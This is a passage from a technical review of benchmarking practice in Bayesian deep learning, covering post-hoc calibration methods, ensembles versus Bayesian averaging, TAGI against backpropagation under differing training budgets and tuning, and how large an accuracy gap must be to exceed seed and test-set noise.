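| Tabular, classical models, more classes | 8 | 65 | 520 |
| Tabular, newer models, two classes | 11 | 30 | 314 |
| Tabular, newer models, more classes | 11 | 8 | 84 |
| Images, two classes | 9 | 3 | 13 |
| Images, more classes | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| ImageNet | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Only 41 of the 1,791 experiments concern images. The main measure is how much a correction lowers the Brier score, and the ranking counts how often each correction beats the others.

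With two classes, the best corrections were close relatives of temperature scaling. If $p$ is the predicted probability of the first class, quadratic scaling replaces it with

$$g(p)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\gamma\ell^2+\alpha\ell+\beta)}},\qquad \ell=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Temperature scaling is the special case with $\gamma=\beta=0$ and $\alpha=1/T$, and the older Platt scaling is the case with $\gamma=0$. Quadratic scaling ranked first on average, followed by Platt scaling and beta calibration, which also has three parameters.

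Structured matrix scaling did best with more than two classes, beating its rivals about 95% of the time on image data. It replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits, which takes 110 parameters for ten classes and 10,100 for a hundred. When Guo and colleagues tried matrix scaling without the structure, it overfitted so badly that the ECE of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 rose from 16.53 to 25.49 points. The new version adds penalties that depend on the numbers of classes and held-out examples. Correction nearly always helped on images, where uncorrected networks won less than 20% of their comparisons. For classical models on two-class tabular data, the best corrections won only about 60% of the time, and leaving the model uncorrected won about half.

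Berta and colleagues include the inventors of the winning methods, quadratic and structured matrix scaling, so they were judging their own work, although the code and data are public. The win rate also does not measure the size of each win, so it does not show how much a network with plain temperature scaling could still gain.

### What scaling cannot repair

One good reply from supporters of Bayesian methods is that temperature scaling needs labelled examples that the network did not train on. Guo and colleagues set aside 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to fit the temperature. At 85% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about half a percentage point with 5,000 images and 3.6 points with 100, and the fitted temperature also becomes less certain with fewer images. Scaling is therefore least reliable on small datasets, where Bayesian methods have some of their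 most plausible successes. The held-out images must also resemble those the network will classify in use, which matters a great deal under distribution shift.

Another reply is that temperature scaling adds no information about individual images. With two classes, the corrected confidence is $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$, where $d$ is the gap between the logits and $T$ is the temperature. Changing $T$ raises or lowers the confidences but keeps the images in the same order, so the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions does not change.

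With three or more classes the claim needs a correction, because the confidence then depends on the gaps to all the other classes:

$$\hat q=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k}e^{-d_k/T}}$$

Temperature scaling can change which of two images gets the higher confidence, so it can raise or lower the AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For example, an image with logits 10, 8 and 0 has a confidence of 88.1% at $T=1$, below the 90.9% for an image with logits 3, 0 and 0. At $T=2$ the first image has the higher confidence, 72.7% against 69.1%. But scaling uses only one set of logits per image. If those logits strongly favor one class for an image that other weight settings would classify differently, no temperature will reveal the disagreement.

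Disagreement among a Bayesian network's sampled predictions did not always help detect errors. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, VOGN's AUROC for detecting errors was no better than Adam's, though MC dropout did beat Adam on AlexNet without augmented images.

### Are ensembles Bayesian?

In reply, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that the success of deep ensembles is evidence for Bayesian averaging, and that it is a mistake to treat the two as competitors.

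The argument starts from the Bayesian model average, which an ordinary network approximates very crudely by putting all the posterior probability on one weight setting. A better approximation needs good weight settings that make different predictions. Two settings from the same region of good solutions often classify nearly every image alike, so the second adds little. Networks trained from different starting points usually end up in different regions and disagree more. An ensemble of five such networks can therefore approximate the average better than a hundred draws from one Gaussian, even though its members are not posterior samples. In a small regression problem, an ensemble's predictions were closer than those of a factorised Gaussian to a reference computed with very long HMC runs.

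Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had argued for distinguishing ensembles from Bayesian averaging. Bayesian averaging assumes that one weight setting is correct and averages over several only because the data have not yet identified it, so with enough data it should settle on one. An ensemble can help even when no single setting is adequate, since the combination can represent functions that no member can. Wilson and Izmailov answer that this distinction holds for some ensembles but not for deep ones, whose members share an architecture and a training objective and would converge on the same explanation as data accumulate.

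The answer seems right about the intention but incomplete about how regions of parameter space are weighted. A posterior weights each region by the probability it contains. A deep ensemble weights its members equally, so each region counts in proportion to how often training ends there, which is not guaranteed to match its posterior probability.

Whether ensembles count as Bayesian changes the meaning of the results of Ashukha and colleagues. If ensembles are a form of Bayesian averaging, the table of equivalents ranks approximations and shows that those confined to one region do badly. If they are not, it shows that ordinary training repeated a few times beats most of the Bayesian methods. The practical advice is the same either way. Wilson and Izmailov also propose fitting a SWAG distribution around each member of an ensemble. On blurred CIFAR-10 images this beat a plain ensemble with the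 same training time, but it needed 20 forward passes per member. Ensembles of IVON networks were also more accurate than ensembles of SGD networks.

### Does the temperature belong to the model?

Whether ordinary networks match Bayesian ones often depends on whether the comparison scores their probabilities straight out of training or after correction.

Ashukha and colleagues treat the network and its temperature as one system. They argue that likelihoods are comparable only at the best temperature for each method, and that the ranking can otherwise be arbitrary. On ImageNet, averaging over altered copies of the image made deep ensembles more accurate but worsened their likelihood before temperature scaling and improved it afterward. The figures of Guo and colleagues show a similar reversal on CIFAR-100, where the small LeNet-5 was far better calibrated than ResNet-110 before scaling but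 worse calibrated after it.

The opposing view is that networks should be compared on their raw probabilities. Wilson and Izmailov argue that miscalibration comes fundamentally from neglecting epistemic uncertainty. If they are right, temperature scaling improves calibration on familiar images without fixing the cause. A method that produces sensible probabilities without this adjustment is also more useful to someone who has no spare labelled data for tuning the temperature.

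Most Bayesian methods also have a setting that controls confidence, and researchers tune it, so comparing them with a standard network whose temperature has not been tuned is unfair. Ashukha and colleagues had to multiply the noise of the Laplace approximation by a factor chosen on held-out images, and the best factor ranged from 0.004 to 0.478 across the networks and CIFAR datasets. For dropout, this setting is the rate, and for IVON it is the starting value of the curvature estimate. A fair comparison reports every method with and without temperature scaling, as Minderer and colleagues did for their ordinary networks.

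Temperature-scaling every method helps show whether a Bayesian network's advantage goes beyond what recalibrating a standard network could achieve. The expected Brier score or NLL of a classifier splits into a calibration error and a refinement error, which depends on how well its outputs separate cases that turn out differently. Berta and colleagues note that no correction applied afterwards can lower the refinement error, and that one-to-one corrections, such as temperature scaling, leave it unchanged. A standard network may therefore be able to match a gain in calibration by using a few thousand labels, but a gain in refinement has to come from better predictions. IVON's higher accuracy may reflect a gain in refinement, as may the lead over temperature scaling that *Bayesian-LoRA* reported on a 14-billion-weight language model.

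## Epochs, batch size and tuning: whether the networks got comparable training

Differences in training can matter more than temperature scaling, which is applied afterwards. Comparison tables often hide these differences because they combine results from papers that used different epochs, batch sizes and tuning. Nguyen and Goulet's comparison of ordinary backpropagation with TAGI, which updates Gaussian weights without gradient descent, lists the epochs and batch size beside each result, so a reader can calculate how much training each network received.

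### TAGI against backpropagation

Nguyen and Goulet trained every TAGI network for up to 50 epochs at a batch size of 16 and took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers. In the table below, "LN" means layer normalisation, which rescales activations across the units of a layer, and "BN" means batch normalisation. The last column gives the resulting number of parameter updates.

| Network and data | Method | Error (%) | Epochs | Batch size | Updates |
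|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | TAGI | 0.64 | 50 | 16 | 187,500 |
| | BP | 0.67 | 1,000 | 128 | 468,750 |
| Three convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | TAGI | 23.6 | 50 | 16 | 156,250 |
| | BP | 23.5 | 150 | 128 | 58,600 |
| | TAGI, LN | 22.6 | 50 | 16 | 156,250 |
| | BP, LN | 27.9 | 100 | 100 | 50,000 |
| | TAGI, BN | 22.0 | 50 | 16 | 156,250 |
| | BP, BN | 21.9 | 100 | 100 | 50,000 |
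| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TAGI | 13.8 | 50 | 16 | 156,250 |
| | BP | 14.0 | 160 | 128 | 62,500 |
| | MC dropout | 17.2 | 161 | 128 | 62,900 |
| | VOGN | 15.7 | 161 | 128 | 62,900 |
| ResNet-18 with half the filters, CIFAR-10 | TAGI | 14.9 | 50 | 16 | 156,250 |

On ResNet-18, TAGI made 20 fewer mistakes than backpropagation on 10,000 test images, and Nguyen and Goulet stress that it needed only a third of the epochs. TAGI processed 2.5 million images and the baseline 8 million, but TAGI made 2.5 times as many parameter updates because its batches were one-eighth the size.

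On MNIST, by contrast, TAGI had less training than the baseline by either count, with a twentieth of the epochs and two-fifths of the updates. It is unclear how much this matters, because the table gives the baseline's error only after its last epoch, and the baseline may have come close to 0.67% long before epoch 1,000.

TAGI's only large win is on the three-layer network, where its error is 22.6% against 27.9% for the baseline with layer normalisation. That baseline comes from a paper comparing normalisation schemes, and its error is higher than the 23.5% a different paper reported for the network without normalisation, so the gap may reflect how badly layer normalisation worked in that one setup. In the other two pairs, TAGI's error is 0.1 points higher after about three times as many updates.

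TAGI took about ten times as long as backpropagation to train the same network. If that ratio holds for each epoch, 50 epochs of TAGI take as long as 500 epochs of backpropagation, about three times the baseline's 160.

TAGI trained for fewer epochs and processed fewer images than the ResNet-18 baseline, but it made more updates and took longer. Updates may not be the right measure of training for TAGI, though, because making nearly ten times as many did not reduce its error on MNIST. For networks with two hidden layers of 800 units, *Tractable Approximate Gaussian Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* reports an error of 1.54% with one image per update and 1.53% with ten. Both runs lasted about 15 epochs, so the first made roughly 800,000 updates and the second 86,000.

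Theory suggests why. Under exact Gaussian conditioning, learning from ten images together gives the same answer as learning from them one at a time, whereas a gradient step averages ten gradients into one move whose size the learning rate limits. For TAGI, the number of images processed is probably a better measure of the amount of learning than the number of updates, so the factor of 2.5 overstates its advantage over the baseline. Small batches still helped it somewhat. Nguyen and Goulet say that they could improve accuracy further with batches smaller than 16, though with less parallel computation, and they leave a systematic study of batch size to later work.

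### The origin of the "BP" row

Osawa and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 baseline using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, which they cut after 80 and 120 epochs. They did not publish an SGD result for CIFAR-10. In their only direct comparison of the two optimisers, on ImageNet, SGD was 1.4 points more accurate. The "BP" label on the ResNet-18 baseline therefore refers specifically to training with Adam.

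Even the batch size of 128 is doubtful. Nguyen and Goulet give 128 for VOGN on this network, but Osawa and colleagues list 256 for VOGN and no batch size for Adam. If Adam also used 256, it made only 31,250 updates, and TAGI made five times as many. VOGN is even harder to compare, because each of its updates averaged gradients over five sampled weight settings for every image, so its 161 epochs contained about 800 forward and backward passes per training image.

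The settings listed for MC dropout on ResNet-18 are a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9, with no running average of squared gradients, which looks like SGD with momentum rather than Adam. The weight penalty also differs from Adam's. The table therefore can't show how much of MC dropout's deficit of about three points against "BP" comes from the optimiser, the penalty or the dropout.

In *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds per method. Their point-estimate network reached 86.34% accuracy and MC dropout reached 87.47%, which is 1.13 points better. Osawa and colleagues found MC dropout 3.15 points worse than their point-estimate network. The two groups' point-estimate networks are almost equally accurate, so most of the disagreement comes from how each group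 trained MC dropout.

Osawa and colleagues also tuned each method for accuracy on the validation images and then reported accuracy on those same 10,000 images, which inflates every method's score. Choosing the best of several runs this way selects partly for luck, and the bias grows with the number of runs. VOGN has eight settings to tune, including a damping constant, a prior precision and the number of weight samples, so it probably benefited at least as much as Adam. The usual remedy is to hold back some of the 50,000 training images for tuning.

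### What an ordinary ResNet-18 can reach

The baseline in the TAGI table has an error of 14%, which is high for this kind of network. Shen and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18 to an error of about 6%.

Related networks did as well or better years ago. Heek and Kalchbrenner (2019), in *Bayesian Inference for Large Scale Image Classification*, reported 5.6% error for a ResNet-56 trained with SGD and batch normalisation. Google's *Uncertainty Baselines*, a library of reference implementations, includes an ordinary Wide ResNet 28-10 with 4.0% error. Both networks are deeper than ResNet-18 and differ from it in design, so their results show the general standard for CIFAR-10, not what the baseline itself should have scored.

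Part of the gap may come from the network rather than the optimiser. "ResNet-18" covers at least two designs. The original, built for ImageNet, shrinks the image sharply in its first layers, which discards a lot of detail when the picture is only 32 pixels wide, and many researchers modify those layers for CIFAR-10. Osawa and colleagues also cropped their training images to 28 by 28 pixels instead of the usual 32 by 32. Either the original design or the smaller crop would worsen the results of every method in their table.

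This weakens the claim that TAGI matches backpropagation, because the baseline it tied with made more than twice as many errors as a good one. A better network design and better augmentation might improve TAGI as much as they improve backpropagation, or TAGI might stall at 13% error while backpropagation reached 6%. The 2021 results don't show which would happen, because nobody trained the two methods under the better conditions.

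Heek and Kalchbrenner's experiment shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. They tested ATMC, a sampling method that adds adjustable noise to gradient updates so that the saved weights approximate draws from the posterior. Batch normalisation does not combine well with such samplers, so they designed a network without it.

| Network and method | Accuracy (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| No batch normalisation, SGD | 91.5 | 0.370 |
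| No batch normalisation, ATMC, one sample | 92.4 | 0.303 |
| No batch normalisation, ATMC, averaged samples | 93.9 | 0.194 |
| Standard ResNet-56 with batch normalisation, SGD | 94.4 | 0.243 |

Heek and Kalchbrenner found that the Bayesian method was 2.4 points more accurate than SGD when both used the same network. That network was designed for the Bayesian method, so requiring the same architecture put SGD at a disadvantage. When each method used a network that suited it, SGD was 0.5 points more accurate but had worse NLL.

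### TAGI's calibration and its AUROC of 0.98

TAGI's calibration on ResNet-18 was worse than the baseline's, with an ECE of 0.143 against 0.082 and an NLL of 0.588 against 0.55. The version with half as many filters was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.046 and an NLL of 0.541, but its error rate was 1.1 points higher than the full network's.

TAGI's use of one noise level for every image can't fully explain the poor calibration, because the half-width network has the same limitation. Poor tuning is another possible cause. Nguyen and Goulet say that the starting noise level is the main setting that still has to change with the size of the network, yet they started their CIFAR-10 networks at the same value of 1, which may have suited the smaller network better. The full network's ECE also varied widely between its three runs. Neither group reports results after temperature scaling, which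 fits a single number, so it is unknown how much of the gap it would close.

The AUROCs reported for TAGI (0.980) and the baseline (0.877) probably measure different things, so they may not support Nguyen and Goulet's conclusion that no backpropagation-based method matches TAGI. Osawa and colleagues define AUROC as how well confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions, while Nguyen and Goulet do not define theirs.

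A rough calculation supports the suspicion that TAGI's figure measures how well the network separates each class from the others. With a 13.8% error rate spread evenly over ten classes, the network recognises 862 of the 1,000 trucks and wrongly labels about 138 of the 9,000 other images as trucks. The true positive rate is 0.862 and the false positive rate 0.015. Using nothing but these yes-or-no decisions, the area under the curve is already

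$$\frac{0.862+(1-0.015)}{2}\approx0.92$$

and ranking images by their probability of being a truck would raise it further. A value of 0.98 is therefore what one would expect from any network with this accuracy.

An AUROC of 0.98 would be extraordinary for error detection. A randomly chosen mistake would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen correct prediction in only 2% of pairs, compared with 12% for the baseline. No network that Osawa and colleagues trained, with any method on either dataset, scored above 0.877. The half-width TAGI network also scored 0.978, which suggests a different formula more than a special ability of one network. Checking this would require scoring TAGI's saved predictions with Osawa and colleagues' definition. Until someone does that, the AUROC column gives no reason to prefer TAGI.

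### Why batch size changes the result

Batch size affects the randomness of training as well as its speed. The gradient from a batch is an average over its images, so if the gradients of single images have variance $s^2$, the gradient from a batch of $B$ images has variance $s^2/B$. Smaller batches therefore make the weight updates noisier.

A single weight shows what this does. Suppose the loss is a simple bowl with curvature $h$, and let $w$ be the distance from the bottom. Each SGD step with learning rate $\eta$ is

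$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(hw+\xi),\qquad \mathrm{var}(\xi)=\frac{s^2}{B}$$

The weight never settles at the bottom. It keeps jittering around it, and for a small learning rate the variance of the jitter approaches

$$V\approx\frac{\eta\,s^2}{2hB}$$

Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 at a fixed learning rate multiplies this variance by eight. Samuel Smith and Quoc Le worked out a general version in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a paper from 2017. They summarise the randomness of SGD in one number, the gradient-noise scale,

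$$g=\eta\left(\frac NB-1\right)\approx\frac{\eta N}{B}$$

where $N$ is the number of training images. With $\eta=0.1$ on CIFAR-10, $g$ is about 39 at a batch size of 128 and about 312 at 16. Smith and Le found that, at a fixed learning rate, test accuracy peaks at an intermediate batch size, and that the best batch size rises in proportion to the learning rate. Too little noise lets the weights settle in narrow regions that fit the training images but generalise poorly, and too much keeps them from fitting at all.

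The formula is for SGD, but the TAGI baseline used Adam. Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Smaller batches make gradients noisier, which raises that average, so they also shrink Adam's steps. This makes the direction of the effect on the baseline harder to predict.

Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei used the same jitter to connect ordinary training with Bayesian inference, in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, also from 2017. In the one-weight example with a flat prior, the posterior variance is $1/(Nh)$. Setting this equal to $V$ gives a learning rate at which SGD's wandering has the same spread as the posterior:

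$$\eta^*=\frac{2B}{N s^2}$$

For 50,000 images and $s^2=1$, the learning rate $\eta^*$ is 0.0051 at a batch size of 128 and 0.0006 at 16. Using 0.0051 with a batch size of 16 would give the SGD weights eight times the posterior variance. This result assumes a bowl-shaped loss and constant gradient noise. Maddox and colleagues, who built SWAG from the path of SGD, showed that such assumptions fail in deep networks. The analysis still complicates tables that contrast "Bayesian" with "BP", because a point-estimate network is one sample from a random process whose spread depends on batch size and learning rate.

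A baseline with a batch size of 128 was not necessarily at a disadvantage. In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018), Christopher Shallue and colleagues retuned the learning rate and other settings for every batch size and counted the updates needed to reach a target error. Doubling the batch size at first halved the number of updates, then helped less and less, and finally did not help at all. They found no evidence that larger batches harm accuracy once the settings have been retuned, and they traced many of the contradictory results in earlier papers to differences in tuning and training budgets.

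TAGI seems to need the same retuning of its noise level $\sigma_V$, which acts as a learning rate. In the MNIST experiments with two hidden layers, the best of the four noise levels tried was 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the width of the network, with one image per update, and 0.4 with ten. Since 0.4 was the highest level tried, the best level for ten images may be higher. The 2020 paper also reports that large batches made training sensitive to the noise level and the starting weights.

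### A baseline stopped after 40 epochs

*On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal, 2018) shows how much an undertrained baseline can distort a line of research. It examines a popular test for Bayesian networks, in which they predict a number from a few measurements on small public datasets. The score is root mean square error (RMSE), the typical size of a prediction's mistake, and lower is better.

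The original version of this test trained every network for 40 epochs and compared the time taken. Later papers trained their own networks to convergence, which takes far longer, but copied the baseline figures from the 40-epoch version. The paper that introduced VMG, a variational method with correlated weights, compared it with MC dropout in this way. Papers on two further methods then compared those methods only with VMG, and so relied indirectly on the same weak baseline.

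Mukhoti and colleagues retrained MC dropout for 4,000 epochs, first with settings from an automatic search and then with settings from a grid search scored on a held-out fifth of the training data. In the table, PBP-MV is a version of probabilistic backpropagation with correlated weights. TAGI's results in the last column and the row counts both come from the 2020 paper.

| Dataset | Training rows | MC dropout, 40 epochs | MC dropout, 4,000 epochs | MC dropout, 4,000 epochs and grid search | VMG | PBP-MV | TAGI, 40 epochs |
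|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 277 | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Boston | 455 | 2.97 | 2.83 | 2.90 | 2.70 | 3.11 | 2.98 |
| Energy | 691 | 1.66 | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1.46 |
| Concrete | 927 | 5.23 | 4.93 | 4.82 | 4.89 | 5.08 | 5.72 |
| Power | 8,611 | 4.02 | 4.00 | 4.01 | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Protein | 41,157 | 4.36 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.13 | 3.94 | 4.70 |

On the Energy dataset, longer training cut MC dropout's error from 1.66 to 1.08, and tuning cut it to 0.54, the same as VMG's. MC dropout's error had been about three times VMG's only because of shorter training and less careful tuning. The network's average log-likelihood, where higher is better, rose from −1.99 to −1.72 with longer training and to −1.21 with tuning, but VMG's was still better at −1.06.

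The effect of further training varies a lot between datasets. At any fixed batch size, 40 epochs on Protein contain about 60 times as many updates as 40 epochs on Energy, and results on Protein improved little with further training. Dataset size is not the only factor, because Boston is also small and its results hardly improved.

Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that MC dropout beats or nearly matches the newer methods, coming second only to PBP-MV on the datasets where it does not win. This slightly overstates dropout's results, since VMG has a lower error on Boston and Protein. Their coauthor Gal is also one of the inventors of MC dropout, and the figures for the other methods come from those methods' own papers, so dropout was retuned and they were not. The central finding, that MC dropout's own score changed by a factor of three with its training budget, does not depend on which method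 wins. That change is larger than most of the improvements reported in the newer papers.

The TAGI paper of 2020 repeated the mismatch. It trained TAGI for 40 epochs to compare it with published results, and its table put the 40-epoch figures for MC dropout next to VMG's. TAGI beats dropout on Energy and Yacht in that table, but loses on both to dropout trained for 4,000 epochs. The paper acknowledges that nobody had optimised the number of epochs for the methods in the table. Longer training might improve TAGI or shrink its variances too far, since it treats each repeated pass as new evidence.

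### Four ways to equalise training

"Comparable training" can mean equal epochs, equal updates, equal compute time or equal tuning, and each rule gives a different result for the same pair of methods. For TAGI and the ResNet-18 baseline, taking the listed batch sizes and the tenfold time ratio at face value:

| Held equal | What it would mean here | Kind of method it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | Stop the baseline at 50 epochs, before its first cut in learning rate | Small batches; heavy computation per image |
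| Updates | Stop TAGI at 20 epochs, or run the baseline for 400 | Large batches; several weight samples per update |
| Compute time | Stop TAGI at 16 epochs | Mature software; batches large enough to fill a GPU |
| Tuning trials | Give each method the same number of trial runs | Few settings; good published defaults |

An epoch limit makes sense when data are scarce or arrive only once, as in a system that learns from a stream. The developers of TAGI consider their method well suited to that kind of learning. With a fixed dataset like CIFAR-10, reusing images only takes more computation, so there is little reason to limit passes. An epoch limit also doesn't account for how much computation each epoch takes. Osawa and colleagues trained the curvature-based optimiser K-FAC for 60 epochs on ImageNet and SGD for 90, but the K-FAC run took twice as long.

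Comparing networks after the same number of updates corrects for batch size but ignores how much computation each update takes. An update computed from 4,096 images takes far more arithmetic than one computed from 16. VOGN's five weight samples per image also multiply the arithmetic per update without changing the number of updates.

Compute time matters directly to users and includes every kind of extra work. The overhead varies widely between methods. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues measured the time per epoch on ResNet-18 relative to a point-estimate network. Variational dropout, which learns Gaussian noise for each unit, took 1.32 times as long, and an efficient version of Bayes by Backprop took 3.28 times as long. But time also depends on the implementation. Software and chips have been optimised for backpropagation for many years, so a time limit puts any new algorithm at a disadvantage,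 even a good one. Counting arithmetic operations avoids some of this problem but ignores how well the operations run in parallel.

Tuning can matter as much as the number of epochs. On the Energy dataset, a grid search cut the error of MC dropout by half, while a hundredfold increase in epochs cut it by about a third. Methods also differ in how much tuning they need. Osawa and colleagues started VOGN from Adam's settings, tuned a version without weight sampling, and only then adjusted the prior, the noise and the number of samples. MC dropout on LeNet-5 was sensitive to the dropout rate. The gap between its training and validation accuracy was 10.3 points at a rate of 0.01, 1.4 at 0.1 and −7.7 at 0.2, which means that the last network was underfitting. TAGI had only its starting noise level left to adjust, and Heek and Kalchbrenner argue that their sampler needs less tuning because it does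 without early stopping and a carefully tuned schedule. A comparison after unlimited tuning would hide the advantage of methods that need less of it.

Methods given the same number of trials can still use different amounts of compute. Based on timings from Osawa and colleagues, 24 hours on their hardware would allow about 45 training runs of ResNet-18 with Adam or 10 with VOGN. A limit on total compute, including tuning, is therefore the most realistic rule for somebody choosing a method. For finding out which method gives the better network, it is more informative to tune every method on held-out images and train it until it stops improving. Plots of error against epochs, updates and time would let readers apply whichever limit matters to them.

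Mukhoti and colleagues ask for identical experimental setups. Data splits, preprocessing, stopping rules and scoring should be identical, but requiring identical learning rates and batch sizes would be a mistake, because settings that suit one method can work badly for another. Shallue and colleagues' results suggest that even one method needs different settings at different batch sizes. Equally thorough tuning is harder to check than identical settings, but it is much easier to check when papers list every value tried.

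A baseline copied from an earlier paper has only the tuning that the earlier group had reason to do. In the TAGI table, the ordinary network's score came from a group that was promoting VOGN and had no special reason to tune Adam as well as possible. The group did tune Adam, though, and the network trained with it was more accurate than the one trained with VOGN.

### Practice since 2024

In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage et al. (2025) present a framework for training and evaluating networks with many uncertainty methods, and they report benchmarks for classification, segmentation (labelling each pixel) and regression. They say no unified tool of this kind existed before. With one codebase, every method can use the same images, network and definition of AUROC, which would have prevented several of the problems in the TAGI tables.

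*py/cuTAGI* (Nguyen, Goulet and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer open-source TAGI library with a Python interface and a fast GPU backend. The tenfold slowdown comes from the 2021 code, so it may no longer apply. The library also makes it practical for researchers outside the original group to train TAGI and a tuned SGD network side by side.

Using shared code or running the baseline oneself doesn't guarantee equal tuning. For example, Shen and colleagues reported two sets of AdamW scores for the language model DeBERTa, and IVON outperformed AdamW when they trained the baseline themselves but not when they took the scores from an earlier paper.

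## How large a gap must be to exceed run-to-run noise

Even with equal training and tuning, two networks' scores would change if someone repeated the experiment. An error rate varies by chance with which images are in the test set, which random seed set the starting weights and data order, and which training images the network learned from. A published gap is weak evidence of a difference between two methods unless it is larger than this variation.

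### The test images

A test set is a sample of all the images a network might face. If a network gets a share $e$ of such images wrong, its measured error on $n$ randomly drawn images has a standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

An error rate of 14% on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.35 percentage points. The variances of two independent results add, so the difference between two such networks has a standard error of 0.49 points. By the usual convention, a gap must exceed about two standard errors, which here is one point, or roughly 100 images. TAGI beat the backpropagation baseline by 20 images on ResNet-18 and by three images on MNIST.

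In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) repeatedly redrew the data for three classification tasks and found that the observed spread roughly matched this formula.

The figure of 0.49 is too large when both networks classify the same images. Some images are hard for nearly every network, and a test set that happens to contain many of them raises both error rates together. A paired test removes this shared variation by counting only the images that exactly one of the two networks gets wrong. If network A alone is wrong on $b$ images and network B alone on $c$, then

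$$\text{gap}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Suppose A makes 1,400 mistakes on 10,000 images and B makes 1,380. The standard error depends on how many mistakes they share:

| Mistakes in common | A alone wrong | B alone wrong | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 (unrelated mistakes) | 1,207 | 1,187 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 380 | 0.28 |
| 1,200 | 200 | 180 | 0.19 |

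The standard version, McNemar's test, suits the dropout results of 2015 because both error rates came from the same trained network and only the prediction step differed. A reduction of 16 mistakes reaches two standard errors only if at most 64 images were classified correctly by just one of the two prediction methods. For the reduction of five mistakes, the limit is six images. A reader cannot run the test from a published table of error rates because it does not include these counts.

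A paired test can show that one trained network is better than another, but training both again with new seeds might reverse the order.

### The random seed

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run was 1.4 points above the worst. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a smaller network with 10,000 seeds, for 30 seconds each. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. On ImageNet, Picard found a standard deviation of about 0.1 points across 50 seeds. Those runs all started from the same pretrained weights, so training from scratch may vary more.

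For networks trained to convergence, Jordan's much larger experiment contradicts Picard's conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set into halves and checked whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. The best quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so a seed's advantage is mainly limited to particular test images.

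The luck comes from borderline images. Of Jordan's 60,000 networks, 36.2% classified one such image correctly and 60.7% another. If the two outcomes were unrelated, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Treating every image as an independent coin flip, with its own error rate $\varepsilon_i$ across seeds, gives a standard deviation for the whole test set of

$$\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)}$$

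which came to 0.145 points, against 0.149 observed. Images that every network gets right, or every network gets wrong, add nothing to the sum.

At Jordan's error rate of 5.58%, the formula for a random test set gives a standard error of 0.23 points. Random variation between seeds on borderline images accounts for 0.145 points of that, and averaging over many seeds removes this part. The remainder, about 0.18 points (variances add, standard deviations do not), comes from which images are in the test set, and using more seeds does not reduce it. Much of it cancels when two methods are tested on the same images.

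Jordan's finding has limits. After only four epochs of training, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 that coin flips would produce, so those networks really differed in quality. Networks also differed in quality when training was unstable or when the test data differed from the training data.

Keeping the best run instead of the average inflates the measured accuracy. If accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the best of ten runs is on average 0.23 points above the mean. Picard suspects that researchers do this without noticing when they adjust a model repeatedly and keep the version that scores highest.

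### The training sample

Everyone who uses CIFAR-10 trains on the same 50,000 images, so repeated runs in a benchmark table don't show how much the results depend on that particular set. Bouthillier and colleagues estimated this dependence on five tasks, including CIFAR-10, by drawing training sets with replacement 200 times and testing on the examples left out. The choice of training data produced more variance than any other source. Starting weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as data order and random choices in the hyperparameter search.

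Their procedure changes the test images along with the training images, and the test-set formula alone accounts for most of the variation they saw. Which 50,000 training images are used may therefore matter little by itself, though the choice matters far more when there are only 50.

They also showed why adding seeds has diminishing returns. If someone tunes a method once and then runs it $k$ times, the runs share whatever was lucky or unlucky about the tuning. With a variance of $\sigma^2$ per run and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs, the variance of their average is

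$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

If the correlation between runs is $\rho=0.2$, the average of a thousand runs is no more precise than the average of five independent runs. In the experiments of Bouthillier and colleagues, averaging even 100 runs that differed only in their starting weights was no more precise than averaging about two full repetitions, each tuned afresh.

### The error bars for TAGI and VOGN

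Nguyen and Goulet give an error of 13.8 ± 0.92% for TAGI on ResNet-18 and 14.0 ± 0.26% for backpropagation. The second number in each pair is the standard deviation over three runs, which Osawa and colleagues also published for most of their results. For standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$, the gap has a standard error of $\sqrt{(s_A^2+s_B^2)/3}$:

| Comparison | Gap in error (points) | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
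|---|---|---|---|
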